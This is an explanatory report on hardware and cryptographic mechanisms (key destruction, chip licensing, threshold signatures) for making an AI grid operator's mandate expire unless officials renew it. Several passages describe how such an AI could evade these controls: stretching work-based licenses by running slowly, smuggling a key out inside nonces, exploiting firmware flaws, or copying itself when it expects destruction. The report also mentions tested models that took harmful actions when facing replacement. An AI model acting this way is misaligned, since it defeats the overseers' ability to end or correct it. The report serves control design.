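In *Reliable Expiration of Data* (2015), a set of conference slides, Perlman describes a version that needs the ephemerizer only after a disaster. The storage system keeps a master key for each expiry date and backs up these keys in a form that only an ephemerizer can decrypt. One key per day for 30 years comes to about 10,000 keys, which is enough for any number of customers. Protected hardware creates the private keys and never copies them out.

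The slides also show two ephemerizers, either of which can recover a master key. This guards against losing one server, but the data stays recoverable if either server fails to delete its keys. If both were required, one failed deletion would not matter, but losing either server would make the data unrecoverable. Designers might instead use several servers and require a set number of them to cooperate, as the League of Entropy does.

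For the grid, an ephemerizer would destroy a key on a set date, whereas timed-release networks publish one. The operators would encrypt every backup of the weights to the key due for destruction on the mandate's last day, so the backups would become unreadable even if the officials did nothing. But this guarantee fails if someone obtained K earlier and kept a copy, because the ephemerizer can't delete that copy.

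### Vanish and the network that remembered

In July 2009, Roxana Geambasu and colleagues at the University of Washington released Vanish, a system designed to make data disappear without anyone having to trust a particular server. Vanish encrypted each message with a random key, split the key into shares and scattered them across the computers of a file-sharing network called Vuze. Those computers routinely discarded old entries, so after a period such as eight hours, too few shares would remain to rebuild the key, and not even the sender and recipient could read the message.

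By September, other researchers had broken Vanish (*New digital security program doesn't protect as promised*, 2009). Anyone could join Vuze under many identities, and the network would give those identities a large proportion of the shares to store. In *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs*, Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues kept the shares they received and could recover the keys to more than 99 percent of messages, at about a hundredth of the cost that Vanish's designers had estimated.

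The designers responded in October with defences that, according to slides from the University of Washington, made the attack about a hundred times harder. That would have restored roughly the cost they had originally expected. Vuze's computers still discarded data only because their standard software did so, and any participant could change that software. Old shares take up very little space, so participants gain almost nothing by deleting them. An AI with 100,000 chips could add a large number of its own participants to such a network. A small group of known servers, each keeping its keys in protected hardware, is harder to infiltrate, though users then have to trust its operators.

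### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

Copying a file leaves no mark on it, and the copy works exactly like the original. To prove that no copy of the weights existed, the operators would have to search every storage device in the world. They can show only that each copy they know about is gone and that the precautions against making others were good.

Two terabytes of weights fit on an ordinary portable drive and take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Operators can make this harder by limiting how much data leaves the building, but that limit doesn't protect the key, which is 32 bytes long and fits on a slip of paper. Encryption makes the weights easier to destroy, but a thief who has already copied the encrypted file needs only the key. The security components must therefore be built so that the key cannot leave them, even at their owner's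 request.

Control over the hardware matters more than the method of erasure. Schneier's *File Deletion* discusses how Amazon deleted a book from customers' Kindles after they had bought it. Amazon could do this because it controlled all Kindles. If a customer had copied the text to their own computer, Amazon couldn't have deleted that copy. Similarly, the grid's operators can erase the weights only from hardware they control.

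### Programs that run only once

Instead of hiding the weights, a developer might try to write a program that runs once, or only until a certain date. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum explain in *One-Time Programs* (2008) why ordinary software can't do this. The user can copy the program before running it. When the first copy will no longer run, he can start the second, which contains no record of the first run.

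A date limit fails for a similar reason. Whoever controls the computer can show the program last year's date or replay an old signed message from a time server. Even a nonce doesn't prevent the replay, because that person can restore the program's entire memory, including its source of random numbers, to the moment before it chose the nonce. The program then chooses the same nonce again, and the old message matches it.

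Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum solve the problem with a simple hardware device called a one-time memory, which stores two secret strings. When the user asks for one, the device releases it and erases the other. The programmer scrambles the program so that each bit of input needs one string for 0 and another for 1, and puts each pair of strings in its own device. A user who enters 101 receives three strings, which unlock the program's output for that input only. The user can still copy the scrambled program, but can't get the strings to run any copy on a second input.

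"One-Time Programs" gives an example that resembles a small mandate. Someone going on holiday in September gives her assistant a supply of one-time programs, each of which can sign one message, and only if it is dated in September. When she returns, he can't sign anything dated October. He could still use leftover programs to sign backdated messages, so recipients need to record when messages arrive.

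The method would take far too much storage to be practical for a large model. Standard scrambling takes about 32 bytes for each basic logical operation, except for those that need no storage. If producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes 100 billion eight-bit multiplications, each with roughly 100 such 32-byte operations, the scrambled program for that token would take up about 320 terabytes. The developer would need a new program for every token. Security also depends on the hardware erasing the second string, so the method still requires trust, in a chip rather than in software.

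### What a proof of erasure establishes

A device can prove that it has erased its memory. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik describe a test for small devices that may contain hostile software. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's entire memory, and the device must show that it has stored all of it. It can send the data back, or return a short code calculated from all the data with a key that the verifier sends last.

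Random data can't be compressed, so a device that secretly keeps 100 bits of its old contents has no room for 100 bits of the new data. The device has a one in 2^100 chance of guessing the missing bits correctly.

The argument holds only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has and the device can't get help from another machine during the test. In a data centre, a chip could pass its contents to a neighbour, take the test and fetch them back. To prevent this, the operators would have to disconnect the chips from one another or test all the memory in the building at once. Even a perfect result would establish only that the old data had left those devices. Someone could still have copied it the week before.

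### The quantum exceptions

Unlike classical data, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this property in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020) to let a recipient prove that he has deleted an encrypted message.

Their scheme stores bits in qubits, such as single particles of light. The sender can prepare a qubit in one of two ways, here called upright and diagonal. The recipient gets the stored bit if he measures the qubit the matching way, but measuring it the other way gives him a random bit and destroys the stored one.

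Suppose the sender wants to encrypt a single bit, 1, using four qubits:

| | Qubit 1 | Qubit 2 | Qubit 3 | Qubit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (secret) | upright | diagonal | upright | diagonal |
| Stored bit (secret) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Result of measuring diagonally | random | 0 | random | 1 |

She adds the upright bits, 1 + 0 = 1, and uses the sum to mask her message, which is also 1. Since 1 + 1 is even, she sends 0 along with the qubits. A recipient who later receives the key, which lists how she prepared each qubit, measures qubits 1 and 3 upright, adds the results to get 1, and recovers the message.

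To delete the message instead, he measures all four qubits diagonally before he has the key and sends her the results. She checks that qubits 2 and 4 gave 0 and 1. This measurement also wipes out the upright bits, so the key is now useless to him. If he had cheated by measuring every qubit upright, he would have had one chance in four of guessing the results for qubits 2 and 4. With 100 diagonal qubits, his chance would be one in 2^100. Cleverer measurements improve his odds, but Broadbent and Islam prove that his chance of success still becomes negligible as the number of qubits grows, even if he has unlimited computing power and obtains the key after deletion.

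The theorem applies to a message that the recipient hasn't read. Once he decrypts it, he has ordinary bits that he can copy, and a later certificate of deletion wouldn't show that he kept no copy. The grid's operators could use the scheme for a backup site that holds an encrypted key to the weights and never decrypts it, but not for the data centres, where the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

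In *Secure Software Leasing* (2020), Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa address programs that are in use. The owner supplies the program as a quantum state, and the customer runs it and later returns it. If the returned state passes a check, the customer should no longer be able to run the program. Ananth and La Placa construct such leases for a narrow class of functions that almost always give the same answer, such as a password checker that rejects nearly every input. They also prove that no method works for all programs, because some functions can't be leased even though nobody could reconstruct them from their inputs and outputs. Both results rely on assumptions about which problems stay hard for quantum computers, and the construction also needs a strong form of program scrambling.

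Quantum leasing schemes work only for certain classes of programs, which do not include large neural networks. A large network gives a useful answer to almost any input, and a customer can record its answers during the lease and train another model on them. No leasing scheme can prevent this, because the recorded answers are ordinary data. The network's size is also an obstacle, since storing two terabytes in recoverable form takes at least 16 trillion qubits.

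Experiments are a long way from storing qubits for five years. In 2025, Hannah Manetsch and colleagues at Caltech reported an array of 6,100 atomic qubits that kept their quantum states for about 13 seconds, and five years is roughly 12 million times as long. A recipient who deletes a message on arrival needs little new technology, because equipment for quantum key distribution already sends and measures individual qubits over optical fibre. But a recipient who wants to be able to read the message five years later needs a quantum memory that nobody has built. Even with such a memory, the scheme would protect a stored key but not the running model, which would still consist of ordinary bits that can be copied.

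### Ending the mandate without destroying the model

When key destruction ends a mandate, the model is lost as well. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to avoid that outcome. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* says it will keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The Decoder reports that the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 repeats the promise for deployed models.

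Anthropic gives four reasons. Users may value a particular model, researchers may want to study it, and, more speculatively, the model might have interests that count morally. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. If an AI that expects destruction is more likely to copy itself elsewhere first, key destruction could make the problem of copies worse.

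Retirement under this policy is reversible. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but still offers it to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues that Anthropic shouldn't have committed to preserving model weights. He thinks it is plausible enough that a developer will discover a dangerous ability, such as helping to design biological weapons, only after releasing a model. Someone could then steal the stored weights, or the AI or a related system could smuggle them out. He also objects to preserving weights to keep a model calm, because he thinks a developer that has to placate a model shouldn't have deployed it.

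Sealing the weights is a compromise. The operators encrypt them, erase the key from every chip and split the key's only remaining copy among several custodians, who must act together to rebuild it.

| Situation after the mandate | Key destroyed | Weights sealed |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate lapsed by mistake | The operators have to train a new model | The custodians can restore the model |
| Investigators want to examine the AI's conduct | They have only logs and other records | They can also test the model itself |
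| Someone steals the encrypted file | The file is useless without another copy of the key | The thief still needs enough custodians' shares |
| Someone presses for the AI's return | No custodian can restore it | The custodians can give in |

For the grid, sealing is better at first because a lapse could be accidental, and a missed 30-day license is a poor reason to destroy a model that took months to train. But the custodians could come under pressure for as long as the seal lasts, and their shares never expire. A reader of Haggstrom's post suggests keeping a dangerous model offline for researchers to study, with a date for its permanent deletion. The grid's operators could combine this with an ephemerizer by encrypting the custodians' shares to a key that expires, say, two years after the mandate ends. Investigators would have time to work and officials could correct a mistaken lapse before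 the sealed copy became unreadable, which would happen without a further decision. Anthropic couldn't do the same with its released models, because it has promised to keep their weights for as long as it exists.

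## Chips that stop without a renewed license

Destroying a key does not disable an unencrypted copy of a model, but the copy still needs chips to run on. Under a scheme called offline licensing, AI chips would stop computing unless an authority kept renewing their licenses. The chips would not need a connection to that authority, because their owner could deliver the licenses by any route, even on a storage device carried into the building, and each chip would check them.

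A renewal works much like the grid's. The chip issues a nonce, the authority signs a license that includes it, and the chip checks the signature and the nonce. But the license grants an amount of work instead of 30 days. The chip adds this allowance to a meter that counts down as the chip works, and the chip stops when the meter reaches zero. Some versions replace the nonce with a number from a counter that only goes up.

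*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into the license, the meter and a "throttling action", which is what happens when the allowance runs out. The chip might shut down, run more slowly or lose one ability, such as moving data to and from memory. On the grid, the throttling action could be a switch to the minimal, pre-approved control program.

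Intel On Demand has been cited as a commercial precedent. Customers buy licenses that unlock certain functions of Intel processors. The service shows that a manufacturer can sell chips that check licenses, but a customer without a license loses only those functions.

### A version for existing chips

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) aimed to design the simplest version of offline licensing, which a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update to chips it had already sold. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and manages a chip.

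Each license in this design is a small signed file that contains the number of clock cycles it allows, the chip's identity number, and its own license number. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.75 billion cycles a second would use these up in 6.6 days, so a 30-day license would need about 4.5 × 10^15.

When the chip starts or a license runs out, the firmware looks in its memory for a new license. It accepts a license only if the signature is genuine, the chip's identity number matches, the allowance is reasonable and the license number is higher than any it has used. It records that number before adding the allowance to the meter. If it finds no acceptable license, it displays an error message and blocks computation.

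Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time more closely than other measures of use. Many chips also have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

Because the license number serves as a nonce, the authority can issue licenses in advance and the chip can store them. As with the timers, stored licenses prevent interruptions but lengthen the overrun. Petrie therefore suggests that, before granting more licenses, regulators ask each chip for signed evidence that it has used its earlier ones.

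The design needs three features that are fairly common in modern chips:

- Firmware verification, so that the chip starts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed.
- Rollback protection, so that nobody can reinstall an older version that has no license check.
- Memory that keeps its contents without power and that outsiders can't alter, to hold the record of used licenses.

Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documentation that the H100 chip has all three, but he couldn't tell how much of the protected memory was free. The record would probably use electronic fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore, and he guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per license, a chip in the grid would need 61 over five years. But the chip loses the rest of its current license whenever it powers off. If it restarted every week, it would use about 260 licenses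 and might run out of fuses before the mandate ended.

Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could develop a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. He thought the work would probably be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining, because a license check doesn't have to distinguish one type of work from another. But within weeks of introducing that restriction, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that removed it from one of its graphics cards. Petrie points out that a single flawed firmware release could disable the license check in the same way, since any chip that hasn't updated past the flawed version can keep using it indefinitely.

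Petrie designed the scheme to stop people from using smuggled or stolen chips. The grid's operators have an easier task in one respect, because they control the buildings and can confirm that every chip has the update. But the AI would run beside the firmware for five years, and it might be better than the firmware's developers at finding flaws.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moved the license check into the chip's circuits. His second design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance, and performs a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing packets of data left or right.

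A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. It rises by a specified amount when the block receives a valid license and falls by one with each operation that the block authorises. At zero, the block stops performing its function, and the resulting errors corrupt the whole computation.

The signature checker takes up most of each block. It needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the entire block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share taken up by 10,000 blocks is

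10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 percent

An attacker usually needs to find only one weak point, but here he has to defeat nearly all of a large number of blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. If he has a 99% chance of defeating each block, his chance of defeating all the blocks on a chip with 1,000 of them is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

As with the backup timers, the calculation fails if the blocks share a flaw. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on the same chip. Some would use other signature methods, including ones that resist quantum computers. Others would replace the random nonce with a counter, which would need about 2,000 one-time fuses for daily licenses over five years. One type uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits, and each license must supply the 50 that the block specifies. Petrie estimates that after 100 licenses,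 someone who had recorded them all would need about a year of guessing to forge another.

An attacker might also try to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that every data path passes through several blocks. The audit would also have to consider partly unlocked chips, because manufacturers routinely sell chips that work with some faulty sections switched off.

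The two designs differ in ways that matter for a mandate:

| | Firmware design (2024) | Embedded design (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | Firmware that the manufacturer can update | Thousands of fixed circuits |
| What prevents reuse | A license number that must rise | A new random nonce |
| What the license measures | Clock cycles | Operations |
| Licenses issued in advance | Yes | No, because the nonce has to come first |
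| After a power cut | The chip needs its next stored license | Every block needs a new license |
| Chips it could cover | Existing chips with the right features | New chips only |

### The chance of a repeated nonce

If a block ever generated the same nonce twice, someone could reuse the old license. To estimate the risk, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licenses per block per day for five years. He gives the total as 36 × 10^12 licenses, but his own inputs give a tenth of that:

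10^6 × 10^3 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^12

A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 10^-26. The paper mistakenly gives 10^-25, which slightly overstates the risk. The chance that any two of the 3.65 trillion nonces match is larger, about 2 × 10^-14, but still negligible.

A faulty or manipulated random number generator is a far more likely cause of repeats. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness in each block, so that an attacker would have to control all of them.

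The main embedded design stores no secrets on the chip, so a thief has nothing to extract, but the block also can't prove which chip it is on. A dishonest owner could send nonces from a smuggled chip to the authority and claim that they came from an approved one. An identity number built into each block and repeated in the license would prevent this, because the smuggled chip would reject a license issued for a different chip.

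The nonces also add up to a lot of data. With 1,000 blocks, each chip has to send out about 16 kilobytes per renewal, and the grid's 100,000 chips would need 100 million block licenses a month. A computer can easily sign the roughly 39 a second this requires, but the seven renewers would have to approve them in batches. Petrie acknowledges that owners of isolated data centres may worry about data leaking out this way. A 32-byte key to the weights would fit in the space of two nonces. Software that sent the key in place of two real nonces would leave two blocks without licenses, but the key would already have left the data centre.

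### Limits on work and limits on time

As Petrie describes them, neither design meets the definition of independence, because both limit work rather than time, like the prepaid meter. An AI that used its chips at one percent of their normal rate could make 30 days' worth of operations last 3,000 days, or more than eight years. The 100,000 chips would then do as much work as 1,000 at full speed. Clock cycles are harder to save, since an idle chip normally keeps using them, but slowing the clock would still make the license last longer.

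O'Gara and colleagues list clock time among the things a meter could track. The embedded design offers another way to limit time, because its blocks lose their allowance whenever the power goes off. If a separate timer like CIDER's cut the power every 30 days unless the renewers postponed it, the AI would lose any allowance it had saved.

Under this rule, an AI that runs a power grid could not help restore the supply after a blackout until its chips received new licenses, and the blackout might have cut off the renewers as well. The data centres would need backup power, and the renewers would need a way to deliver licenses without the usual network. Petrie suggests satellite links or physical transport.

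### Flexible guarantees

A license permits a chip to run but doesn't control which program it runs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo calling for research and funding, proposes a device that would control both whether a chip runs and what it runs. Instructions would have to pass through a secure processor beside the AI chip before the chip could execute them. The processor would check each computation against rules that several governments or other parties had approved together, and these parties could change the rules without replacing the hardware.

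One possible rule requires an unexpired license for computations of a certain size. Another encrypts a model's weights so that they work only on other chips with the same protection, which would prevent a thief from running stolen copies on ordinary hardware. Like the encryption of stored weights, this second rule would have to apply from the start of training.

The memo's design also includes a tamper-protected real-time clock, which would give licenses an end date, something Petrie's meters lack. Sensors would detect any attempt to open the case. In response, the device might ignite a thin layer of nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the chip. Batteries would keep the sensors running during shipment, and one proposed fail-safe would destroy the chip if all power failed.

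This last feature makes sense for a chip that an enemy might capture. In the grid's data centres, a dead battery could destroy a healthy chip, and a bad batch of batteries could destroy thousands. If people might renew the mandate, it is safer for the chip to lock than to destroy itself.

The memo rated the readiness of its components on a standard nine-level scale. The ratings ranged from level 2, meaning little more than a concept, to level 6, meaning a prototype that works in realistic conditions. The memo set level 7 as the minimum goal and aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

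### How licensing can fail

The designers have proposed a countermeasure for each main class of failure, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of hardware.

| Failure | What it requires | Proposed countermeasure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused license | A repeated nonce, or a way to restore an old record of used licenses | Random nonces or one-time fuses | Both are established technology, but nobody has shown them protecting licenses on an AI chip |
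| Physical tampering | Laboratory equipment and time with each chip | Scattered blocks, and cases that detect opening | Some commercial security modules erase their keys when someone opens them, while scattered blocks exist only on paper |
| Induced faults | Physical access and precise timing | Fault detectors, and many blocks that check at different times | Engineers have designed and evaluated detector circuits, but not in Petrie's blocks |
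| Supply-chain changes | An insider at the designer or factory | Audits of the design, and inspection of sample chips | Inspection methods exist, but denser chips make hidden changes harder to find |
| Stolen signing key | An insider or a break-in at the authority | Several signers, and separate keys for separate batches | Secure key storage and joint signatures are in everyday use |

Reuse is the best understood of these problems. A chip that keeps its license record in ordinary memory is vulnerable even if it signs the record, because someone can restore an old copy whose signature is still valid. One-time fuses prevent this because they can't be reset once burned. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes that the chip request a new license at every start and include random data in the request.

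Tampering is harder to assess. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It might use a focused ion beam, which can cut and rejoin a chip's wiring. Petrie argues that the most common type is too coarse for the circuits on current AI chips and that the attacker would need thousands of precise edits per chip. This is plausible, but it is based on analysis, not on attacks on a finished chip. O'Gara and colleagues report that ion beams and electron microscopes are becoming cheaper and that nobody has extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips. Engineers developed many of these protections for smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed case also has to let out a lot of heat. O'Gara and colleagues suggest testing first on reconfigurable chips,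 which doesn't require an AI chip designer's cooperation.

False alarms are a problem too. If each chip's tamper sensor gave a false alarm once every 100 years on average, the grid's 100,000 chips would still produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. The operators could cope if each alarm locked only that chip until an engineer inspected it.

Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits to detect changes made in the supply chain. If one percent of the chips have been altered, inspectors need to examine about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 100 of the grid's 100,000 chips have been altered, they need to examine about 3,000. Inspection destroys the chips, so the larger sample would cost $90 million at an assumed price of $30,000 per chip. A change to the master design is cheaper to look for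 because every chip contains it, but an inspector may not recognise it as hostile.

A stolen signing key defeats every block, however many there are. In the firmware design, the manufacturer can recover by replacing the authority's public key with an update, but anyone who stole the manufacturer's own signing key could also replace it. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit, so neither an attacker nor the authority can replace it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects only some of them. If the authority lost its private keys instead, the chips would stop for good once their allowances ran out, so he also wants encrypted backups in several places.

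For the grid, the software-based failures matter most at first, because the AI cannot physically tamper with the chips and the operators guard the buildings. That changes if the operators themselves want the AI to continue after its mandate ends, because they would have physical access, plenty of time and no need to hide.

### Where licensing stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no company was known to sell an AI chip that needed a renewed license to keep running. Lawmakers and Nvidia were focusing on the more limited goal of finding out where chips are.

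The main U.S. proposal was the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on chips that go to or move within foreign countries. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could hide smuggled chips before an inspection they expected. The act also wouldn't apply to a chip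 that an American company bought and used in the United States.

The law would reveal where a diverted chip was but wouldn't let anyone switch it off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), a Spanish-language account of an interview in MIT Technology Review.

The interview was with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said that when he raised the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm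 his account. The exchange was about tracking, so it is not evidence that a licensing system would work.

Supporters hoped to pass the act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defense bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. At the start of December, lawmakers were still trying to attach the chip measures, and Rehman expected the final text that month.

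In May 2025, Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper license under export controls. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. According to Infobae, he intends to introduce a stricter proposal in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its license before connecting.

That would be much closer to offline licensing, but its effect on an AI's mandate would depend on how often the chips had to check for a license. A chip that checks only when it starts can keep running for as long as it stays on. For the mandate to lapse by default, the license would also have to expire, and the chip would have to stop when it did.

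Nvidia objected to built-in controls in 2025, arguing that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", the Taipei Times (2025) reported. A published license check would not be secret, but it would still let someone stop other people's chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia accepted a form of tracking when it announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which confirms which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia said it would also check customers' sites after delivery.

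Fleet Intelligence is a program on the customer's servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. Chips from the two newest generations can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The program only reads data, and Nvidia has said the program doesn't allow remote control of the hardware, according to Parameter. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement. It also announced no penalties for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

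A licensing authority could use such a tool to confirm that a chip is where its owner claims before renewing its license. But if the data stopped arriving, the chip would keep working.

### How much computing power licensing would cover

Even if every new AI chip needed a license from tomorrow, the old ones would still work without one. Their share of the total depends on how fast the total grows. Suppose the world's installed AI computing power doubles every D months and no old chips wear out. After t months the total is 2^(t/D) times what it was, while the unlicensed part hasn't changed, so

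unlicensed share = 2^(−t/D)

Petrie cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. With D = 10, the unlicensed share after 36 months is 2^(−3.6), or about 8 percent. The result is sensitive to the growth rate:

| Months since licensing began | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 10 months | Doubling every 14 months |
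|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30% | 44% | 55% |
| 24 | 9% | 19% | 30% |
| 36 | 3% | 8% | 17% |
| 60 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 5% |

The unlicensed share shrinks as old chips wear out. If half of them had failed or been scrapped after 36 months and the total still followed the ten-month trend, the unlicensed share would be 4 percent. A firmware update that reached half of the old chips would have the same effect, although the owners most likely to misuse their chips would be the least likely to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

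In 2024 Petrie expected hardware licensing to take two to four years to reach new chips. If it took three years and computing power kept doubling every ten months, the unlicensed stock would grow to 12 times its original size before manufacturers sold the first licensed chip. O'Gara and colleagues therefore put a high value on methods that work on existing chips.

The formula also assumes every manufacturer takes part. If 10 percent of new computing power came from companies outside the scheme, the unlicensed share after 36 months would be about 17 percent instead of 8, and it would never fall below 10. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, gives a reason to expect such companies. In 1998 Congress placed American satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without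 American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. The author fears that new requirements for chips would similarly help Chinese suppliers, and he reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026.

He is arguing against export controls and location tracking, but a license that can switch off a customer's chips would give buyers a stronger reason to choose another supplier. An agreement that covered all the major manufacturers would remove most of the alternatives. Without one, a government could still require licensed chips for its own grid, but it couldn't stop a copy of the AI from running on unlicensed chips abroad.

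A falling share can also be misleading, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, after 36 months each old chip would be as useful for training as about 23 had been at the start. Across the plausible range, that number runs from about six to almost 150.

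If training a model good enough to run the grid takes 1,000 old chips when licensing begins, training an equally capable one three years later might take about 44. The computing power needed to run a model may fall at a different rate, and a stolen copy of the original wouldn't become more efficient by itself. But someone with the copy could use its answers to train a smaller model.

Whether the old chips matter therefore depends on the danger. If the worry is that an unlicensed AI could outcompete the licensed ones, the right measure is the old chips' share of computing power, since better algorithms help everyone. But if a fixed level of ability is enough to do serious harm, better algorithms make the old chips more dangerous each year until they wear out.

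## Who holds the keys to renewal

A licensed chip runs for anyone who has a valid license, so whoever can sign licenses controls the chips. If one official held the signing key for the grid, they could extend the AI's mandate alone, and the mandate could lapse if they died or were incapacitated. The designers avoid both problems by dividing the key among seven renewers and requiring a quorum to sign.

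### Splitting a key into shares

Secret sharing divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them reveal it and k − 1 of them reveal nothing. Adi Shamir, who co-invented the time-lock puzzle, published the standard method in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k determine a curve with k coefficients.

Suppose a dealer wants to share the number 42 among three people so that any two can recover it. She works modulo 97, a prime number, and picks a random slope, 71. Her line is

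f(x) = 42 + 71x mod 97

The dealer gives the three people f(1) = 16, f(2) = 87 and f(3) = 61. The first two can recover the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0, by calculating 2 × 16 − 87 = −55, or 42 modulo 97. One person alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 97 possible secrets fits that person's share with exactly one slope. For a quorum of five, the dealer uses a curve with four random coefficients instead of one. Real keys need a prime far larger than 97.

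### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures let the renewers sign a license without combining their shares of the key. Each renewer uses a share to make a partial signature, and anyone can combine k partial signatures into one ordinary signature. The chip checks this signature against a single public key, as it would for any other license. If the renewers combined their shares every month instead, the computer that did so would briefly hold the whole key, and anyone who controlled that computer could keep a copy and issue licenses from then on.

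The toy numbers show why this can work. Suppose a signature were just the message's hash multiplied by the private key, 42. For a hash of 10, the signature would be 42 × 10 = 420, or 32 modulo 97. The first renewer instead multiplies the hash by their share, 16, which gives 63 modulo 97, and the second multiplies it by 87, which gives 94. Combining these results in the same way as the shares gives 2 × 63 − 94 = 32, the correct signature, without either renewer learning the private key.

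With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide the signature by the hash to get the key. Real schemes, including the one the League of Entropy's servers use, replace the hash with a point on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to undo the multiplication.

The renewers don't need a dealer either. Each of the seven can choose a random number and split it into seven shares, one for each renewer. Each renewer then adds up the seven shares they receive, and the total is their share of the private key. The key itself is the sum of the seven random numbers, which nobody has ever seen.

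The renewers can also refresh their shares without changing the key, by splitting the number zero into new shares and adding one to each existing share. In the toy example, adding 10, 20 and 30 changes the shares to 26, 10 and 91. The first two still give 2 × 26 − 10 = 42, but an old share no longer works with a new one. If the renewers refresh every month and erase the old shares, a thief has to steal a full quorum of shares within one month.

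### How many must agree

A larger quorum makes it harder to renew the mandate wrongly and easier to miss a renewal by accident. Suppose that in each monthly round a renewer has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, which means that a bribe, threat, hack or deception would get a signature out of them. Suppose also that each has a 10 percent chance of being absent, and that all these chances are independent. A wrongful renewal needs at least k compromised renewers, and a renewal fails if at least 8 − k are absent:

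P(wrongful) = Σ C(7, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(7−j), for j from k to 7

P(missed) = Σ C(7, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(7−j), for j from 8 − k to 7

Here C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of seven. After the first licenses, the five-year mandate needs 60 renewals.

| Quorum | Wrongful renewal, one round | Missed renewal, one round | Wrongful renewal, 60 rounds | Accidental lapse, 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
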